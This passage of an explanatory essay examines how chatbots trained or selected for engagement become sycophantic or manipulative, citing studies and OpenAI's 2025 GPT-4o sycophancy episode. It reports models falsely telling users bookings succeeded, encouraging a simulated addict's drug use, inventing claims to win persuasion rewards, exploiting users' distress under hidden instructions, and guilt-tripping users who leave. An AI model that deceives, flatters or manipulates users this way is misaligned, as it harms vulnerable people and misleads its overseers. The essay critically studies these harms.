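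Some of this work clearly helped users. The share of replies in which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and the team largely fixed a fault that made the model answer Hindi speakers in English. The paper presents the product as serving social connection and well-being, but it reports no measure of loneliness, dependence or whether users were glad of the time they spent on it.

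Version 12 was the failure. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest figure for any version, yet breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. Training had produced replies that the reward model wrongly scored highly but that people did not find more engaging.

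Nie and colleagues responded by trying to keep that preference rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. The 65% limit is a rough guide at best, because version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth.

The team also decided against using predictions of users' reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It gave four reasons:

- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, so the prediction favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
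- They often give one at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common.
- Reactions vary between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the use and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction, and the reward model gives the latest reply the credit or blame.

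The team kept two predictions to help choose training examples, whether the user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would leave a thumbs-up. The models write several replies to a message, the software keeps the best, and engineers train the next version on it. Users' reactions still shape the chatbot, but only by favouring replies that a model already produces. The team made the change mostly for technical reasons, because the signals were too easy to exploit, and still aimed to increase engagement.

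### Engagement, satisfaction and selection

Critics often describe all these methods as "optimising for engagement", but they cover three practices with different risks.

A developer that targets engagement trains its model to make people use the product more, as Nie and colleagues did. The added use counts as success even if people keep chatting out of loneliness or habit.

A developer that targets satisfaction trains its model to produce replies that people like. Han and colleagues did this with heart reactions, which they chose partly because they predicted retention. Satisfaction and engagement can rise together. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a search assistant on RedNote, a Chinese social platform, trained on several measures of answer quality. In a live test, the assistant improved all the main engagement measures, apparently because people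 got what they needed from one answer and had less reason to rephrase their question. But targeting satisfaction gives users little protection when they like being flattered.

A developer can also train a model for something other than usage and then release whichever version users return to most. *SERM* (2026) trained a model to judge the relevance of search results and measured retention only in the final test. The share of users still active after 14 days rose by 0.036%, while negative feedback fell by 1.2%. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it tested finished versions of GPT-4o in April 2025, although that update had also involved training on thumbs-up ratings, according to The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025).

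Choosing between finished versions usually optimises a model for usage less strongly than training does. Suppose a developer has ten versions whose effects on usage and on welfare each follow a bell curve. The most-used version will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for usage. If usage and welfare correlate at 0.3 across the versions, that version's expected effect on welfare is 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.46 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is −0.3, it is 0.46 below. Choosing the most-used version therefore helps users when the versions people use more also tend to be better for them, which is more likely for a spreadsheet assistant than for a romantic companion.

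The pressure from choosing among versions also grows slowly with their number. With a hundred to choose from, the winner would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Training goes further because it produces new behaviour at every step, including behaviour that was rare or absent when anyone checked the measure's reliability. For example, a goodbye in an ordinary conversation often did mean a contented user, but it stopped meaning that once the software was rewarding goodbyes. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law.

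The difference shrinks if engineers build each new set of versions from the last winner. After enough rounds, selection can greatly change a model in whatever direction the measure favours, even if the training software never receives usage figures.

### Learning which users to manipulate

An average across users can rise while a small group of them is seriously harmed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before Meta published either paper. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other models, in four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel booking, advice about risky choices, and politics.

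Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

In the therapy setting, the researchers had most users give good ratings only to sound advice, and a minority give good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habit while giving everyone else sensible answers. The Washington Post describes one such conversation, in which the chatbot told Pedro, a fictional recovering addict, to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week. It did this only when its stored notes indicated that he depended on its guidance.

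Training on user approval rewards a model for telling groups of users apart and giving each the response it approves of. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone has an approval rate of 98%, and one that encourages everyone has a rate of 2%. A model that encourages the first group and is honest with the second reaches 100%. In an A/B test based on ratings, it would appear to be a two-point improvement over the model that is honest with everyone.

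The obvious safeguards did not work well. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, a model trained with users of whom 2% were open to manipulation scored no differently from the original model. Carroll told The Washington Post that only the companies would be able to detect such conversations.

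The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers designed them to reward bad advice. In the main version, the users' profiles also suggested that they were gullible or over-reliant, although the result held when the researchers didn't tell the model this. The study shows that a model trained on ratings can learn to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority, if such users exist and their conversations reveal their vulnerability. It doesn't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them, or that any company's product has learned to exploit such people.

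### Training to win sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers compared pairs of messages and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and the audience's reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used another model to check the messages for false or misleading claims.

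| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, even as its posts became more popular. Most of the other increases are small in absolute terms, and the abstract sometimes pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. Still, though no one had asked the models to deceive, five of the six comparisons in the table showed more harmful behaviour after training.

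El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions by Llama. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans. The comparison didn't test whether the misleading descriptions were the ones that persuaded them.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. They gave each trial a fixed list of evidence, which made false claims easier to identify, and rewarded the models for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. With a sceptical juror whose belief in guilt began at 10%, the smaller model raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after. Its invented claims also rose from about one per trial to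 more than six. This behaviour carried over to conversations about selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of training.

Logical argument also persuaded the juror, but the models earned the same reward for persuading it with made-up claims. Not all of these claims were deliberate deception, as the models also became worse during training at recognising their own false claims when asked about them. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining instructions on honest persuasion, a few good examples and a penalty for dishonest methods. A developer can therefore limit the damage, but it first has to decide which methods it does not want and find a way to detect them.

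### Other routes to the same behaviour

A company can push a chatbot towards its commercial goals without training it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund every time. With it, the model cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

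Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 exploited customers' distress or lack of money to do it. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. This suggests that a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, at least when the instructions come from businesses that use the model.

Sycophancy can also enter a model before anyone trains it on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. After learning from examples of good answers, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

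This weakens the common claim that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't contradict Meta's results. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on prepared comparisons, whereas Han and colleagues used reactions from a live product. Han and colleagues changed only the weight on hearts, so the extra cheerfulness and the farewells must have come from that weight. A developer that stopped training on users' reactions would still have to deal with any flattery its model had learned earlier. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes developers more responsible for sycophancy, and users less so, because developers choose the examples.

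## Sycophancy and the 2025 ChatGPT updates

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It undermines the idea that people return to a chatbot because it did them good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT so sycophantic that it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's statements and interviews with its staff show in unusual detail how the company chose between favourable usage figures and its employees' doubts.

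### Sycophancy, politeness, warmth and agreement

The best way to detect sycophancy is to change what the user wants to hear while keeping the facts the same. Suppose two flatmates argue over a bill, and each asks the same chatbot who was right. If it sides with both of them, its answer depends on who is asking. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) uses similar pairs of stories that describe one conflict from opposite sides.

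Politeness affects how a chatbot delivers a judgment. A polite reply might thank a novelist for sharing a manuscript and then explain that the plot doesn't work. A reply that says the plot "could perhaps be tightened", when no publisher would accept the book, is harder to classify. Every word is true, but the reply is sycophantic because it is so gentle that the novelist doesn't realise the book is unpublishable and sends it to fifty agents.

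Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether calling an ambulance sooner would have saved his father. If it probably would have, telling him it would have made no difference is sycophantic, even if it is kind. The chatbot could instead comfort him, point out that he couldn't have known, and leave the medical question alone unless he asks again. This tells him nothing false, and he may not need an estimate of his father's chances. But if his mother has the same heart condition his father had, he needs to know that minutes matter, and leaving that out would be sycophantic.

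Justified agreement can look exactly like sycophancy. If a user asks "Are you sure?" about a wrong answer, a chatbot should withdraw it, but a chatbot that gives way to every challenge would do the same. To tell them apart, a tester also has to challenge correct answers.

### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user as a person. This can happen without the chatbot agreeing with anything the user says. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user by contradicting them.

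The researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers to judge them. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. According to The Decoder, the most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

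On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. The typical model took a clear side on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it openly endorsed the act in roughly one reply in ten. Reddit users' judgments are also a questionable moral standard, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results using the judgments of paid online workers.

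They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves as the author of one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the author's actions. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do, and the other half used one that disapproved. The table shows how participants who received endorsement differed from the others on seven-point scales.

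| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Tone made no measurable difference to either outcome in the table, so a developer can't fix the problem by making a flattering chatbot sound less friendly. People trusted a reply labelled as AI less than one they believed a human had written, but it influenced them just as much.

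The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which are closest to real use. All three experiments measured the effects of a single exchange, and the scales recorded what people intended to do, not what they did. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

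### Why a developer might leave it alone

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot 6–9% more. They also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Developers collect very similar measures. A reward model trained on users' preferences would learn to give high scores to replies that endorse the user, and an A/B test might show more people coming back. If a company reduced flattery, these measures would get worse at first, even if its users' friendships improved.

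Users would be slow to correct the mistake. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser more objective. The harm also falls partly on people outside the conversation, such as a friend who never gets an apology. That friend may not use the chatbot, so even a perfect measure of user satisfaction would miss the harm to them.

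Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces are unlikely to solve sycophancy, but their evidence supports a weaker version of that claim. A score 13% higher on a seven-point scale doesn't mean 13% more visits, and people's feelings about a chatbot may change after months of use.

### Whether people want more of it

Some users notice ChatGPT's flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from the second half of 2025. Users complained about compliments at the start of every answer. Some tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas to see whether it would object, and others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. But people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health often sought affirmation and said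 it helped them. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the study can't show how common either attitude is.

Two experiments suggest that making chatbots more sycophantic than they already are does not make users like them more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, people found it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were slightly less likely to want it again. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people discuss policy questions or improve their emails with one of four versions of an OpenAI model. Participants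 liked two deliberately sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one, but found a version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose flattering chatbot was about as sycophantic as products already on the market. People seem to prefer the current level of affirmation to noticeably less, and to gain nothing from noticeably more. This suggests that developers have a commercial reason to keep sycophancy at its current level but little reason to increase it. However, a minority of users may want much more affirmation than the average user does, and a company can provide it by letting users choose a chatbot's personality.

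Conlon and Schwardmann also found that slanted advice can help users. The ordinary chatbot in their study offered 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. Even slanted advice included facts and objections that people had missed. The more sycophantic version lost nearly all of this effect. A sycophantic chatbot can therefore be better than no advice but worse than a less sycophantic version of the same chatbot.

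Quarrels with friends may be different, because people care more about being right and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with an AI every other day. The researchers gave each version of the AI the same instructions on tone and varied only whether it affirmed, challenged or stayed neutral about the user's views. People who used the affirming version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They chose it because it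 was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

### How HH reached the public

OpenAI had been training its models on users' preferences for some time before April 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method. Some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to another Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision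 to kill the AI model*.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began to receive strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Late that month OpenAI released an update that staff called GG.

A version called HH clearly won the A/B test of candidates for the April update. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But Model Behavior, the team that checked its tone, said it "felt off". It pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. HH had done well on every formal measure, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because some experienced people distrusted it. OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April, and Altman announced that the update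 had improved both intelligence and personality.

Users began to mock ChatGPT's sycophancy almost at once. One user asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. When another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived, ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised.

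Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities.

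OpenAI's second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and was more specific. The update combined several changes to memory, data and the use of feedback, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

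OpenAI also admitted that its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It had considered holding HH back because the testers were uneasy, but released it because the users who tried it liked it, a decision the company called "the wrong call".

The two explanations are compatible, but the second shows that the problem went beyond training. A bad mix of training rewards produced the flattery, and when OpenAI decided whether to release the update, it took users' enjoyment of the flattery as evidence that the update was good.

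OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. These accounts could both be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection. But if the people who made the decision knew about the discussion, they overruled a specific warning, which is worse than missing a vague one.

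Restoring GG did not solve the problem either. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until August, more than three months after Altman publicly criticised it.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

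Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died, including Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the default model on by far the most popular chatbot, so this doesn't prove it was more dangerous than its rivals. But the transcripts often show the behaviour that testers had disliked in HH. For example, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to alert national security agencies.

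In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the new model gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, also judged it safer, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

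Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without warning, but restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company later said these subscribers needed more time to move creative work to GPT-5 and preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

It's hard to say whether this decision respected users or gave in to a harmful attachment. Some had lost a tool they relied on for writing, and could reasonably object to a company replacing it overnight. Others were attached to the behaviour that OpenAI had just tried to remove. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide one night in April 2025, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Both his account and the reports of delusions can be true, because a model that affirms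 everyone will sometimes affirm a person who badly needs it.

### How many users show signs of trouble

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users at the time, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, and signs of emotional reliance in 0.03%, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

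These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because some users may already have had symptoms of psychosis or mania. But the weekly figures understate how many people show signs over a year, unless the same people show them every week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be underestimating the risk, since studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI took the sample after introducing a less validating model, so the estimates are weak evidence of how common such signs were in the spring.

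An A/B test can easily miss harm this rare. Suppose a test gives a new version to 500,000 people and the new version doubles the number who show signs of psychosis or mania, from 350 to 700. Even if all 350 extra people stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who return would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, less than the typical variation from chance in a test of that size. If they instead became absorbed and returned every day, the share would rise. Counting the people whose conversations show these signs would clearly reveal the increase, because 350 extra people is about 11 times the typical chance variation in that count. In spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

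### The Code Orange memo and the end of GPT-4o

By mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", so people who wanted warmth could have it without it being the default.

The same month, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to his memo with the 5% target for daily active users. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman called in December for "better use of user signals", although staff had warned about overusing such signals and OpenAI had partly blamed one of them for HH.

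On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models now offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying users could choose it, and they had to select it again for every new chat. The Journal estimated that 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people, which would be around 1% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers.

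OpenAI's public announcement didn't mention safety as a reason. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that a Syracuse University researcher had analysed posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them. Software companies could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

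### Growth or a missing test

Some of this history suggests that the desire for growth overrode good judgment. OpenAI's published rules for its models already included an instruction not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI staff had argued in 2020 about Replika, an app that provided artificial friends using OpenAI's technology, before the two companies parted ways. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results that included return visits than to its testers' doubts.

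Other facts fit OpenAI's explanation that it lacked a test. HH passed the formal checks, and nobody had a metric to weigh against its good results. OpenAI withdrew HH three days after completing the release, even though it had succeeded at bringing people back. A company that cared only about usage would probably have kept it and waited for the mockery to pass. OpenAI also chose a less validating successor and eventually retired a model that some of its most loyal subscribers loved.

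The missing test for sycophancy explains the release of HH fairly well, and OpenAI's priorities help explain why the test was missing. Two years after it began tracking hourly use of ChatGPT, the company still had no release test for sycophancy, which its own rules prohibited. If a company measures use carefully and safety only loosely, a growth target can influence its decisions even when nobody chooses growth over safety.

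OpenAI can't explain its later decisions in the same way. By the end of April it knew that GG was too sycophantic, but kept it for its other abilities. By October it knew that a warmer model could harm some people, yet Turley treated the safer model's failure to connect with users as a competitive emergency in his message. The published accounts don't show that he wanted the flattery back, and a chatbot can connect with people by being more useful. But his message put staff under pressure to recover something that GPT-4o had provided partly through flattery.

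Much of the inside evidence comes from anonymous employees, who may remember events selectively or have grievances. But the central fact comes from OpenAI itself, which says that testers had doubts and that it released HH because users liked it. The next hard case will be an update that leads more users to return but fails a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI has promised to block.

### Current models and release tests

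Sycophancy has persisted since GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The messages covered 30 decisions, each from a user leaning one way and a user leaning the other. An even-handed adviser would therefore give arguments for and against the user's leaning equally often on average. All 102 models gave supporting arguments more often. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

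GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the two models in the main experiment, were on average more sycophantic than 73.5% of the other models. About 64% of the arguments in their first replies were supporting arguments. The test covers only first replies to questions about economic and social decisions, so it can't detect a model that starts out balanced but becomes sycophantic after an hour of conversation.

Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, factual questions and then had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. The model's accuracy was 59.6% with its ordinary settings and 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy first and change its position only for a good reason. On another test, it agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% with the same instructions. A developer can therefore reduce sycophancy a good deal without new training, if it accepts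 lower ratings for respect and satisfaction. Better still, it could look for instructions that keep the gain in accuracy without lowering those ratings.

After HH, the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results were good. It also planned to try some updates with volunteers before release. In October 2025 the company introduced tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, it said these topics would become part of the safety testing for future models.

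Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that, on OpenAI's new tests, the October version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of cases involving emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version, and in 92% of cases involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, up from 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The low starting scores therefore exaggerate how often GPT-5 failed in ordinary use. OpenAI also wrote the tests, defined good behaviour and used other AI models to grade the answers, so the scores measure progress towards its own standard.

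Some protections don't appear to make a chatbot less appealing. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", which help it recognise a risk of suicide or violence that becomes clear only over time. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without them.

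## Emotional attachment and designs that keep users talking

OpenAI's release tests now cover unhealthy emotional dependence, so the company has to decide when a person's bond with a chatbot becomes bad for them. Hours of use are a poor guide, because a translator may work with ChatGPT all day without becoming attached to it, while a widower may talk to a companion app for ten minutes a night and dread losing it. Companion apps are chatbots sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika offers each user a single artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI offers millions of characters, many of them made by users.

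### Heavy use, reliance, attachment and dependence

Heavy use means spending a lot of time with a chatbot or sending it a lot of messages, which a company can measure directly from its logs. Heavy use may do no harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on online games in which the most committed players did better than lonely people who played casually.

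Reliance means counting on a chatbot for something, such as a decision or comfort after a bad day. People show it when they act on the chatbot's advice or save up problems to discuss with it. Whether reliance is harmful depends on how good the help is and how the person would manage without it.

Attachment is an emotional bond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) borrows four signs of it from research on children and parents: people keep an AI companion close, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it to do other things. In one survey De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Attachment can be good for people, as attachment to pets often is.

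Dependence means that someone feels they need the chatbot and keeps using it even though it damages their life. Convincing evidence would include failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep and neglected friends. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is weaker evidence, because people also feel sad when a good holiday ends.

### What each feature offers the user and the developer

A human-like voice makes a chatbot easier to use for people who can't type well, and a personality can make a dull task pleasant. Both also prolong conversations. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, people spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with a text chatbot and 6.16 with one that had an expressive voice. The benefit to users is less clear when a chatbot claims to have feelings for them. According to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026), OpenAI barred such claims in the version of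 ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August 2026. Elgan concludes that OpenAI could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to because the harm is profitable. The company clearly has the technical ability, but its reason could also be a belief that adults should decide for themselves.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations spares people from explaining their illness or divorce again. It also makes them less likely to leave, because they would have to start over with a rival chatbot. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. These participants clearly noticed the memory and saw the model as slightly more of a friend, but didn't find it more engaging. Memory alone seems to have had little emotional effect, at least over a month, so its main commercial value may be that it makes switching inconvenient.

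A question at the end of a chatbot's reply is helpful when the chatbot needs the answer, such as which country a user asking about tax lives in. If the chatbot has already given a complete recipe and asks whether the user would like a wine to go with it, some users will be glad of the offer and others will reply out of politeness. A developer that measures success by the number of messages would count both replies as successes.

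Some companion apps also send unprompted messages. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples "How are you feeling" and "Are you mad at me?" The first could be welcome to someone housebound, but the second creates a false quarrel for the user to resolve. Either can turn an inactive user into a daily one. A company that wanted only to benefit users could let them choose whether and when to receive such messages.

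Making users feel guilty for leaving is the hardest of these designs to justify. A person writing a romantic drama with a chatbot may want a clingy character, but most people who say goodbye want to go. De Freitas argues that a companion that appears distressed exploits people's instinct to look after others. Leaving then means abandoning someone who seems to need them, as well as giving up a source of comfort. The developer gains usage time, which brings in advertising revenue on some apps.

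Companion apps usually offer basic conversation for free and charge for extras. Charging for intimacy can be fair to an adult who wants a romantic chatbot and knows the price, and it reduces the need for advertising. But the more attached someone becomes, the more they will pay to keep the relationship. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with its chatbot, according to the 2024 loneliness paper, so its maker has good reason to charge for romance.

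### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

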